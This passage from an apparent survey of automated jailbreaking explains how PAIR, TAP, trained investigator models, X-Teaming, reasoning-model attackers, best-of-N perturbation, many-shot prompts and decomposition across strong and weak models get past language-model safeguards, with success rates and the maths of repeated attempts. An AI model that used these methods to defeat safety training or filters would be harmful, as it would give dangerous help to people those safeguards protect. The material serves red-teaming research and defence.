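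The researchers tested PAIR on 100 harmful requests, using Mixtral, an open model, as the attacker. It succeeded on 88% of them against Vicuna 13B, 73% against Gemini Pro and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama 2 7B and none against Claude 2.1. A success on Vicuna took about half a minute and cost less than three cents, whereas GCG needed nearly two hours on a specialised chip.

A more capable attacker model didn't always do better. When Vicuna was the target, GPT-3.5 succeeded as the attacker on 69% of requests, while Vicuna, a much smaller model, succeeded on 78%. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training got in the way. Hofer and colleagues also found that safety-tuned attackers sometimes refused to write adversarial prompts. However, *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025) showed that several leading models could still be made to act as attackers, sometimes even against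 themselves.

### Branching and pruning

A PAIR loop follows a single line of attempts, so an unpromising idea can use up all its rounds. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, turned the line into a tree. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), uses a second helper model, the evaluator, to decide which branches to continue:

1. The attacker model writes four new versions of every prompt that is still in the running.
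2. The evaluator deletes versions that no longer ask for what the original request asked for.
3. The target replies to the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. Otherwise, the program keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts, with their histories, for the next round.

The search stops after ten rounds. PAIR is the special case with one new version per round and no pruning.

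In the paint shop, the evaluator would save a query by deleting a question about which paint suits a bathroom. But it might also delete the question about Prince, which is well disguised because it doesn't appear to ask about the mixture at all.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 harmful requests, with Vicuna 13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded and the average number of queries to the target.

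| Target | PAIR success | PAIR queries | TAP success | TAP queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

To see what each addition contributed, the researchers attacked GPT-4 Turbo again with one removed at a time. Without branching, success fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the search up to 40 times per request to compensate. Without the off-topic check, success fell to 72% and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Off-topic prompts can take the ten places from better ones. The difference between 84% and 72% is only six requests, so the saving in queries is stronger evidence that the check helps.

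The prompts often worked on related models. Of 42 that TAP found on GPT-4 Turbo, 24 also worked on GPT-4, but only six worked on Claude 3 Opus.

### Training an attacker

PAIR and TAP start a new search for every request. Training an attacker model takes more compute at first, but the trained model can then write prompts for new requests with little searching.

In their reinforcement learning, Perez and colleagues rewarded each question with $-\log(1-r)$, where $r$ is the judge's estimate of the probability that the reply is offensive. The reward is about 0.7 when $r$ is 50% and 4.6 when $r$ is 99%. It depends only on the reply, so the hundredth question about invisibility gets the same reward as the first. Researchers call the resulting loss of variety *mode collapse*. Perez and colleagues tried to prevent this by penalising the attacker model for drifting from its starting point, measured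 by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The questions about invisibility came from the run with the weakest penalty.

Later methods encouraged variety more directly. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) used the target's internal activity to select a diverse sample of its outputs, and *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) rewarded the attacker model for asking questions unlike its earlier ones.

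*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes an "investigator" model trained to write a prompt $x$ that makes a target model give a desired reply $y$. The team included researchers from Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies AI models' behaviour. Writing such prompts is hard to learn from scratch, but getting a reply from a prompt is easy, since anyone can send the target a prompt and record what it returns. The researchers collected many such pairs and trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its reply. They then had it write several prompts for each desired reply and trained it to prefer those that made the reply more likely.

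The full objective has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_m(y\mid x)\big]+\beta_1H(p_\theta)-\beta_2H(p_\theta,p_m),$$

where $p_m$ is the target and $p_\theta$ the investigator. The first part rewards prompts that make the target likely to produce $y$. The entropy $H(p_\theta)$ is higher when the investigator spreads its choices over many different prompts. The last part penalises prompts that the target itself finds improbable, which discourages gibberish of the kind GCG produces. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much variety and readability count.

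Some training runs still collapsed. The investigator learned to ask the target to repeat the desired text, which in the paint shop would mean "Repeat after me: purple". The researchers therefore trained a series of investigators and gave each new one the reward

$$\log p_m(y\mid x)-\lambda\log p_{\text{earlier}}(x\mid y).$$

If the earlier investigators had a one-in-two chance of writing a prompt, the second term adds about $0.7\lambda$. If they had a one-in-a-million chance, it adds $13.8\lambda$, so a new trick scores much higher than an old one. After one investigator learned to use repetition, the next learned to begin with a topic or heading that led naturally to the text. For "purple", it might have started a list of Prince's albums.

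These investigators succeeded on 100% of the requests in a subset of a standard set against Llama 3.1 8B, and on 98% against Llama 3.3 70B. Both targets are open models, and training the investigators relied on a target's token probabilities, so the result is weaker evidence about closed models that return only text.

### Attacks over several turns

In all these jailbreak methods, the whole attack has to fit into one message. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a team of language models to carry out the attack over a conversation. A planner, GPT-4o, writes up to 50 plans for each request, each with a character, a setting and a route from a harmless opening to the real question. For the paint shop, one plan might have a gardener start by asking about lavender.

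The attacker model, Qwen2.5 32B, then writes the messages, and a verifier scores every reply from 1 to 5. If the score drops, an optimiser rewrites the last message and tries the new version. If the plan runs out before the conversation reaches its limit, the planner extends it. An attack on a request counts as successful if any reply under any plan scores 5.

On requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, the team succeeded 98.1% of the time against DeepSeek V3, 94.3% against GPT-4o and 87.4% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. PAIR succeeded 39% of the time against GPT-4o. When allowed more plans and turns, the team succeeded 67.9% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% against the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

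Successful conversations took only about four turns. Against a version of Llama 3 8B that the researchers had trained to resist multi-turn attacks, the success rate rose from 70.7% with ten plans to 97.6% with 40, so the high figures partly reflect how many plans the team can try.

### Reasoning models as attackers

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) replaced the team with a single reasoning model, which can plan in a private scratchpad before each message. They gave it one set of instructions containing the harmful request and a list of possible tactics. The conversation opened with "Hi!", and the attacker then had ten turns without further help.

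The study tested four attacker models against nine target models using 70 requests. Three judge models later scored every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 meaning detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests drew a top-scoring reply in at least one of the 36 pairings, so it is not the success rate of a typical attack on a typical model.

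The figures for individual models also appear to combine results across opponents. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of requests against at least one target, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply to 90% of requests, GPT-4o to 61%, o4-mini to 34% and Claude Sonnet 4 to 3%. These attackers had no special training for the task, and the specially trained attacker in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* did far better against Claude Sonnet 4.

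Qwen3 did badly mainly because it kept telling the target its plans. It also sometimes mixed up the roles and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 often stopped after a success, and in some cases refused to continue once it recognised what it had obtained. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail.

To test whether reasoning made the difference, Hagendorff and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before replying, as the attacker on a random subset of requests. Only four of 900 replies earned the top score. Their conclusion that advanced reasoning is essential for high success rates is probably too broad, because X-Teaming did well with an attacker that wasn't a reasoning model. A reasoning model may do for itself the planning that Rahman and colleagues had assigned to a separate planner. Most of the tactics the reasoning models used were already in their instructions.

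### The capability gap

If stronger models make better attackers, every new release could endanger the models already in use. But stronger models may also be better at recognising attacks. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They removed the refusals from 22 open models so that these would cooperate as attackers, then ran PAIR, TAP and two other methods on more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The success rate for each pair is the share of 50 harmful requests on which that pair's best method worked within 25 attempts.

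They measured ability by the share of questions a model answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. If the attacker scores $a$ and the target $t$, the capability gap is

$$\delta=\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The researchers then fitted a curve for the success rate $s$:

$$\log\frac{s}{1-s}=k\delta+b.$$

The median values were $k=1.73$ and $b=-0.79$. With these values, the predicted success rate is 31% when the two models are equally capable. An attacker that scores 80% should succeed 71% of the time against a target that scores 60%. If the scores are reversed, the predicted rate falls to 8%.

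Four early Llama models resisted much better than the curve predicted, probably because of heavy safety training that sometimes made them refuse harmless requests. Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores on the exam's social-science questions than with their scores on science and mathematics. The researchers suspect that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge, but stronger models score higher on nearly everything, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

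Panfilov and colleagues also used the curve to forecast how often human red teamers will succeed. They assumed that a person would score 89.8% on the exam, which gives an 11% success rate against a model that scores 95%. The forecast depends on exam scores being a fair measure of jailbreaking skill. It also leaves out learning, since a person can reuse a trick that worked on an earlier request, while the study's attacks started afresh each time. The researchers acknowledge that better attack methods would also shift the curve.

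Two papers from 2026 offer indirect tests. In experiments by Hofer and colleagues, GPT-5's prompt injections succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3 4B but only about 5% of the time on GPT-5 itself. This fits the predicted direction, although hijacking an agent is a different task. The results of Hagendorff and colleagues fit less well. Llama 3.1 70B gave top-scoring replies to 33% of requests, far fewer than the more capable DeepSeek-V3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them far more often than Claude Sonnet 4, which came out the same year. The capability gap is probably more useful for comparing models with similar safety training than models from different developers.

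### Do the loops just fool the scorer?

A search for high scores may find replies that the classifier wrongly rates as harmful. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, the classifier gave a 99% probability of toxicity to a polite reply in which Llama 2 explained that cats can't really be friends with humans. None of the human participants drew a reply that scored above 50%, which the paper presents as evidence for the strength of automated red teaming. But if other high scores were similar mistakes, the program may have outscored people partly because it was better at fooling the classifier.

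Over many attempts, even a small error rate in the judge can make a false success likely. Suppose the target always refuses, but the judge wrongly marks 1% of refusals as successful attacks, independently each time. With PAIR's budget of 90 queries, the chance of at least one false success is $1-0.99^{90}$, or about 60%.

The usual remedy is to have a second, independent judge check the results. If that judge also erred 1% of the time, independently of the first, it would let through only one in a hundred of those false successes. The protection is weaker if the two judges tend to make the same mistakes, as models trained on similar data might. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used a panel of three judge models to re-examine each of the remaining successes. It found that adaptive loops accounted for most of them.

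The evidence suggests that fooling the scorer explains only part of the attacks' success. Panfilov and colleagues counted successes with a classifier that was not used in the attack loop. When they changed the judge inside PAIR but kept the same attacker, success over 25 attempts barely changed. A better judge helped only with picking the best prompt. Mehrotra and colleagues relabelled TAP's results by hand, without knowing which method had produced each reply, and found a similar pattern. In *X-Teaming*, GPT-4o guided the attack and counted the successes, but a separate classifier gave the same verdict in 84.5% of cases on average. Even if every disagreement were a false success, the average success rate would fall by only about 15 percentage points.

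In the study by Hagendorff and colleagues, the attackers had no access to the judges' scores, so they couldn't adjust their messages to raise those scores. Hofer and colleagues used a model's scores to guide their search, but they counted successes with a program that checked whether the agent had carried out the action, such as sending an email.

No comparable program can check most harmful explanations. Independent judges can agree that a reply looks like the requested instructions even if those instructions are wrong. In an earlier version of their paper, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) say they verified some outputs by hand but couldn't rule out that the target models had made up others.

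## What do more attempts and longer prompts buy?

PAIR could get up to 90 replies from its target for each request, and X-Teaming did much better when it could try more plans. An attacker can also simply retry without helper models. The gain from retrying depends on $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

### The repeated-attempt formula

An attempt fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, all $K$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the chance of at least one success is

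$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Suppose a question gets the paint shop's assistant to say "purple" once in a hundred tries on average. A customer who asks it 90 times has about a 60% chance of hearing the word, and one who asks 300 times has about a 95% chance. If each try independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $K$ tries fail is $(1-p)^K$, which is close to $e^{-pK}$ when $p$ is small. So if training cuts $p$ to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many tries for the same chance of success.

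Independence means that a failed attempt has no effect on the next one. This reasonably describes someone who opens a new conversation each time and learns nothing from refusals, but not PAIR, whose attacker model reads its failures, so $p$ can change from one round to the next.

### Why experiments show power laws

Some requests are much easier to break than others, so a test set has no single per-attempt success probability $p$. The share of requests still unbroken after $K$ attempts is the average of $(1-p)^K$ over all requests. The first attempts break the easy requests, and progress slows because the hard ones are left.

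Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that $p$ follows a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. The average $p$ is $a/(a+b)$, and a smaller $a$ puts more requests close to zero. The share still unbroken is then

$$\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(b+K)}{\Gamma(a+b+K)}\;\approx\;\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,K^{-a}\quad\text{for large }K,$$

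where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The right-hand side is a power law: every tenfold increase in attempts divides the unbroken share by $10^a$.

For example, if $a=0.5$ and $b=49.5$, the average $p$ is 1%. The table compares this case with a set of requests that all have a $p$ of 1%.

| Attempts per request | Unbroken if every $p$ is 1% | Unbroken if $p$ varies |
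|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 57.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 21.7% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 7.0% |

A test with one attempt per request couldn't distinguish the two sets. In the varied set, about a tenth of the requests have less than a one-in-6,000 chance of being broken on each attempt, and these take the most attempts to break. Between the last two rows, the unbroken share falls by a factor of 3.1, close to the $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ that the power law predicts. The power law is a poor approximation when $K$ isn't much larger than $b$. At 100 attempts, it would give an unbroken share of 70% instead of 57%.

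Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent $a$ appears exactly when the density of $p$ near zero behaves like $p^{a-1}$, whether or not the distribution is a Beta. The hardest requests therefore determine the shape of the curve at large budgets, even though each request on its own still follows the simple formula.

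Feng and colleagues used their version to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts per request from the first 100. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also showed that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the wording did worse than a specially trained attacker model on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

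The ranking of defences can also change when attackers get more attempts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that a defence that stopped 99.8% of single attempts failed on 12 of 100 requests when the attacker had 100 tries at each, while a defence that stopped only 95.6% of single attempts failed on 10.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with repeated attempts. A program makes small random changes to a request, such as capitalizing letters or scrambling the middle of a word, and sends the result. It keeps sending new variations until a judge accepts a reply or the budget runs out. The paint shop might receive "wHat dO rED and bULe mAKe?" and then thousands of other versions. The program needs only black-box access and doesn't use failed attempts to choose later changes.

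The researchers tried up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 harmful requests. They checked apparent successes by hand and counted a reply as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single unaltered request worked 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests within the first 100 versions.

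For images, the program displayed the request as text and varied its font, size, colour and position. With up to 7,200 versions of each request, it got harmful answers to 56% of requests from GPT-4o and 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For audio, it changed the speed, pitch and volume of a spoken request and added background sounds. It got harmful answers to 71% of requests from OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime and 59% from Gemini 1.5 Pro.

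Hughes and colleagues fitted the success rate (ASR) after $K$ attempts with the curve

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR})=cK^{-d}.$$

When most requests are broken, the left side nearly equals the share of requests still unbroken, so this is almost the same power law as before. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the final success rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The success rate against Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law predicts. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack could break every request within the budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the rise.

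Random sampling alone accounts for some of the successes, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also got harmful replies by repeating unchanged requests. But with 500 attempts, changing the wording drew harmful replies from GPT-4o to 56% of requests, 22 times as many as repetition alone. Changing the wording also kept most of its effect at the lowest sampling randomness.

When the researchers resent the successful text versions, these worked only about 30% of the time, and the researchers found no pattern that separated successful versions from failures. The difficulty of a request was more consistent, since requests that needed many attempts on one model usually needed many on others, with rank correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. This supports the idea that $p$ varies between requests for reasons that models share.

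### A trap model from physics

In September 2026, Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argued that the power law is only an approximation. Biroli adapted a model that physicists use for glasses, in which particles sit in traps and escape when random heat carries them over a barrier. In this analogy, a refusal is the trap and a harmful reply is an escape. For request $r$ and altered version $v$, the chance that one reply is harmful is

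$$p_{r,v}=\min\big(1,\;e^{-\alpha_r-\eta_{r,v}/T}\big).$$

The barrier $\alpha_r$ is the same for every version of a request. Each version adds its own random barrier $\eta_{r,v}$, drawn from an exponential distribution whose rate depends on the request. The sampling temperature $T$ sets how random the replies are. If $\alpha_r=2$ and $T=1$, a version with $\eta=1$ succeeds $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, of the time, and one with $\eta=4$ succeeds about 0.25% of the time.

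In the model, $\alpha_r$ and the logarithm of the exponential rate are each normally distributed across requests. The model has five parameters: two averages, two spreads and a correlation. A request's average success chance is then roughly log-normal, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed. This distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the exponent rises slowly with the number of attempts instead of staying fixed.

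Biroli tested the statistical model on five open AI models with three to nine billion weights. For two Qwen models, parameters fitted on at most 100 versions of each request predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 versions to within a factor of about 1.2. The Beta method was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. In one test, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. A rising exponent would also explain why the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were too low for the models they broke most often.

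The model also explains why some experiments find a sudden switch from a power law to a much faster, exponential decline. A test set is finite, and once there are enough attempts to succeed on even its hardest request, that request alone determines the rest of the curve. The switch comes later when the test set contains more requests.

Evidence for the physical picture is mixed. The AI model's internal activity before it replied to an altered request predicted 69% of the variation in how well different versions worked, as expected if each version has its own barrier. But most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which a customer can't do. A check with altered letters gave similar results, though. The main judge was also poor, since a human audit of one model's replies found that only 14% of those it had flagged were harmful. The forecasts held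 up with stricter judges, so the shape of the curve is better supported than the barrier heights. The physical picture doesn't cover attacks that learn from failures, such as GCG and PAIR.

### Many examples in one prompt

Repeating a request leaves $p$ unchanged, but a longer prompt can raise it. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) introduced the attack of the same name. The attacker sends a long invented conversation in which an assistant answers many questions it should refuse, then adds the real request at the end. For the paint shop, the prompt might show 200 invented customers who each ask for the name of a colour and get it. Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning, and here the examples teach the model to comply.

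On Claude 2.0, the attack never worked with five examples but worked consistently with 256. The success rate on weapons, disinformation and similar requests was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens. The researchers also measured the probability of particular harmful replies after $n$ examples, and found that on average

$$-\log P(\text{harmful reply}\mid n)=Cn^{-\alpha}+c.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $C=8$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $c=0$. The probability of a harmful reply is then $e^{-4}$, or about 2%, with four examples, 37% with 64 and 61% with 256.

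More safety training raised $C$ but hardly changed $\alpha$, even when the training included many-shot prompts. In the invented case, doubling $C$ would force the attacker to use four times as many examples, which delays the attack but doesn't stop it. In-context learning of harmless tasks followed the same kind of curve, so a developer who suppressed in-context learning to block the attack might also make the model less useful. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the examples. A simple warning placed before and after the prompt worked better than training. It cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test with 205 examples, but the researchers didn't measure its effect on ordinary use.

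Attackers can combine longer prompts with repeated attempts. Hughes and colleagues put 100 invented examples in front of each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples alone succeeded on only 6.3% of requests. When the researchers also made random changes on each attempt, they reached a 74% success rate with 274 attempts, compared with about 6,000 without the examples.

### Long prompts and newer models

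*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law on Llama 3.1 8B, but other studies of open models that year found less regular patterns. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that prompt length mattered more than the number of examples, and that harmless examples often worked as well as harmful ones. Success could rise, fall and rise again as the prompt grew. *PANDAS* (2025) also found that more examples didn't always help, and suggests that developers may have trained newer models against many-shot prompts of particular lengths. Both studies counted successful replies, whereas Anil and colleagues fitted their 2024 curve to probabilities. The results therefore don't directly contradict each other, but the newer ones make it risky to extrapolate that curve to later models.

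Prompt length alone now seems to have little effect on whether most leading models reply safely when the harmful request is stated openly. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) placed 100 harmful requests word for word inside long texts and asked 15 models a neutral question about the contents. The average rate of safe replies fell from 100% with no added text to 95% at 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%, while Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%.

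These prompts contained no examples of an assistant complying, so they don't test many-shot jailbreaking. There is little evidence about how well that technique works on the newest models. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), a study of a defence, lists models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Separate safety classifiers may be weaker on long inputs than the models they protect, since *LongGuard* (2026) found that 15 classifiers missed more unsafe content as the surrounding text grew.

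### Millions of conversations

For a provider, the attempts come from all its users together. If conversation $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If each of a million conversations has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. An ordinary test is far too small to rule out such risks. If 1,000 test conversations produce no failures, the true rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million similar conversations.

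*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from a small test by estimating each prompt's $p$ instead of recording one pass or failure. In its model, the highest $p$ grows with the number of prompts, and each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies $-\log p$ for the worst prompt by a constant. If the highest $p$ is one in 10,000 among 100 prompts and one in 1,000 among 1,000 prompts, the constant is 3/4, and the forecast for the highest $p$ is 0.6% among 10,000 prompts and 2% among 100,000.

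In a test that used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. Such forecasts are useful as warnings, but a forecast of 1% could still mean a true risk anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The method also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, but an attacker who adapts to the model will write different ones.

### When attempts aren't free

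The repeated-attempt formula also assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. On a hosted service, a rate limit slows the attacker, and every failed attempt may attract attention. Anthropic runs classifiers afterward to detect attempted as well as successful jailbreaks, investigates patterns of violations, and may act against the account.

Suppose a provider closes the account after any given failure with probability $s$. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds from that account is

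$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)s}.$$

If $p$ is 1% and $s$ is 5%, this is 17%, however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. Without the risk of closure, 90 attempts would give a 60% chance of success. An attacker with five accounts that the provider fails to connect also has a 60% chance, so the protection depends on recognising the same person behind different accounts. It also depends on speed, because an attacker who sends thousands of requests at once may succeed before anyone reviews the first, and a rate limit helps by giving reviewers time.

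With an open model on the attacker's own computer, nobody counts the attempts, and each one costs only computing time.

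## Can requests that are each acceptable lead to a harmful result?

The attacks described so far end with a reply that the developer wanted the model to refuse. A person can also reach a harmful result through replies that each look harmless. Suppose the paint shop wants to keep secret which colour red and blue make. A customer asks where the mixture sits on a colour wheel, and the assistant replies that it sits opposite yellow. In a separate conversation, the customer asks for a flower whose colour sits opposite yellow, and the assistant suggests lavender. Neither reply gives the secret away, but the customer can work it out by combining them.

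They can, in a *decomposition attack*, where the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable, then combines the answers. Gradual escalation also starts with innocent questions, but it ends with a reply the model should have refused to give. A pure decomposition attack never produces such a reply, so strictly speaking none of its messages is an adversarial input.

### Combining a strong model with a weak one

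*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies attackers who combine a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker open model that usually answers them, though often badly. Many harmful tasks can be split into a difficult but harmless part, which the attacker gives to the strong model, and an easy but harmful part, which goes to the weak one.

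In one experiment, the attacker wanted working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw. The researchers used 100 programming tasks with three possible flaws each. They asked a Claude 3 model to write a secure program, without mentioning the flaw, and then asked an open model to add it. GPT-4 judged whether the result worked and contained the flaw. To check that combining the models mattered, the researchers also had each model do the whole task alone, in one step or in two. The table compares each open model's better result alone with its result when combined with Claude 3 Opus, which never succeeded alone.

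| Open model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

The gain varied a lot. Llama 2 70B benefited most because it could edit a good program but rarely write one. Mixtral gained only six points. The same approach worked with pictures. An image generator that refuses nudity drew a person in an unusual setting, and a weaker one then edited the picture to add nudity. This succeeded 30% of the time, compared with at most 2% for either generator alone.

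When a person couldn't see how to split the harmful task, Jones and colleagues had the weak model write three harmless tasks that resembled it. The strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as worked examples. On 130 hacking tasks, this raised Mixtral's success rate from 10.8% to 21.5%.

A language model wrote the programming and hacking tasks and another judged the results, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The researchers also didn't try very hard to jailbreak Claude, and a good jailbreak might have done better on some tasks. But a defence against jailbreaks wouldn't have stopped these attacks, because Claude was only doing ordinary programming.

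### Measuring what the attacker learns

A judge that looks for forbidden replies would find none in the conversations about the colour wheel and the flower. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed measuring harm by how much an attacker learns from all the answers together. If the attacker gives the correct answer a probability of $p$ before the attack and $p'$ afterwards, the leak is

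$$p'\log\frac{p'}{p}.$$

Suppose the customer starts with four equally likely colours, so purple has a probability of 25%, and ends up 90% sure that the answer is purple. With natural logarithms, the leak is $0.9\times\log 3.6$, or about 1.15. If the probability had instead risen from 0.1% to 0.36%, the ratio would be the same, but the customer would still know almost nothing. The formula multiplies the logarithm by $p'$ to account for this, so the leak would be only about 0.005.

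The researchers tested this on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. A smaller model attacked Llama 3.1 70B, which had filters on its inputs and outputs. The attacker wrote three subquestions, read the answers, wrote three more and then chose an option. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, the average leak on biology questions was 0.95 for decomposition and 0.43 for a version of PAIR. On chemistry questions, it was 0.48 for decomposition and 0.32 for PAIR, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With Llama 3.1 8B as the attacker, decomposition did clearly better on both subjects.

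Glukhov and colleagues suggest that PAIR struggles because it must disguise a forbidden question and still get a clear answer to it, whereas each subquestion can provide some useful information. The attacks typically used about six messages, far fewer than the 90 in the original PAIR experiments, so PAIR might do as well if it were allowed more messages.

### The cost of limiting what people learn

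The same paper proves that limiting this kind of leak makes a model less useful. Suppose a provider wants no answer to leak more than $\epsilon$ on average, and the most revealing answer would leak $L$. One method is to return the real answer with probability

$$t=\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{L},\,1\right)$$

and a blank one otherwise. If $L$ is 0.5 and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, users get one real answer in ten, whether or not they mean any harm.

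Leaks also add up. If the answers are independent in the sense the theorem requires, $k$ of them can leak up to $k\epsilon$ in total. To limit the total leak from 100 answers to 0.5, the provider would need an $\epsilon$ of 0.005, at which only one answer in a hundred would get through.

Blank answers are a crude defence, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any method that keeps the leak below $\epsilon$ limits how much honest users can learn when they want the same knowledge as the attacker. This affects people such as art students, who want to know about the same mixture for a good reason. Users who want different knowledge can still learn a lot, so a customer who asks how long paint takes to dry needn't lose anything.

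The theorem shows that a trade-off exists, but not how severe it is for real users. A provider can't calculate $L$ without knowing what every possible attacker already believes. The result for many answers also assumes that the defence can't use earlier conversations.

### Harder questions and newer models

An attacker gains little from a strong model if a weak one could have done the job. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, argue that most safety tests are too easy to detect any real gain. They define *uplift* on a set of tasks $T$ as

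$$\Delta(T)=r_{\text{attack}}(T)-r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

the share of tasks an attacker completes with the strong model's help minus the share the weak model completes alone.

The researchers generated 4,800 multiple-choice questions and kept those that strong models agreed on, safety-trained models refused to answer, and weak models usually got wrong. Only 50 biology questions remained. The table shows the share of these that an attacker answered correctly by asking directly, by using the best of four jailbreaks, and by decomposition. For the last column, the researchers had trained a weak model to write better subquestions.

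| Target | Direct question | Best jailbreak | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting a request into subquestions had its largest advantage against GPT-5, the model that best resisted jailbreaks, though GPT-5 still answered only about half of the subquestions. A jailbreak worked better against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions anyway.

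The right baseline for the uplift is the weak model alone, which could score near chance by guessing. GPT-5's rise from 1.3% to 50.6% does not measure the uplift, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The researchers also accepted an answer as correct if three strong models agreed on it, without having experts check it.

Multiple-choice questions imitate a project poorly because a project may have many workable answers. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) instead uses 600 harmful goals from 12 domains. Two target models answer the same subquestions, another component combines each model's answers into a result, and four judge models choose the result that would help the attacker more. This shows which target model is more helpful to an attacker, but not whether either result would work.

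### The espionage campaign of 2025

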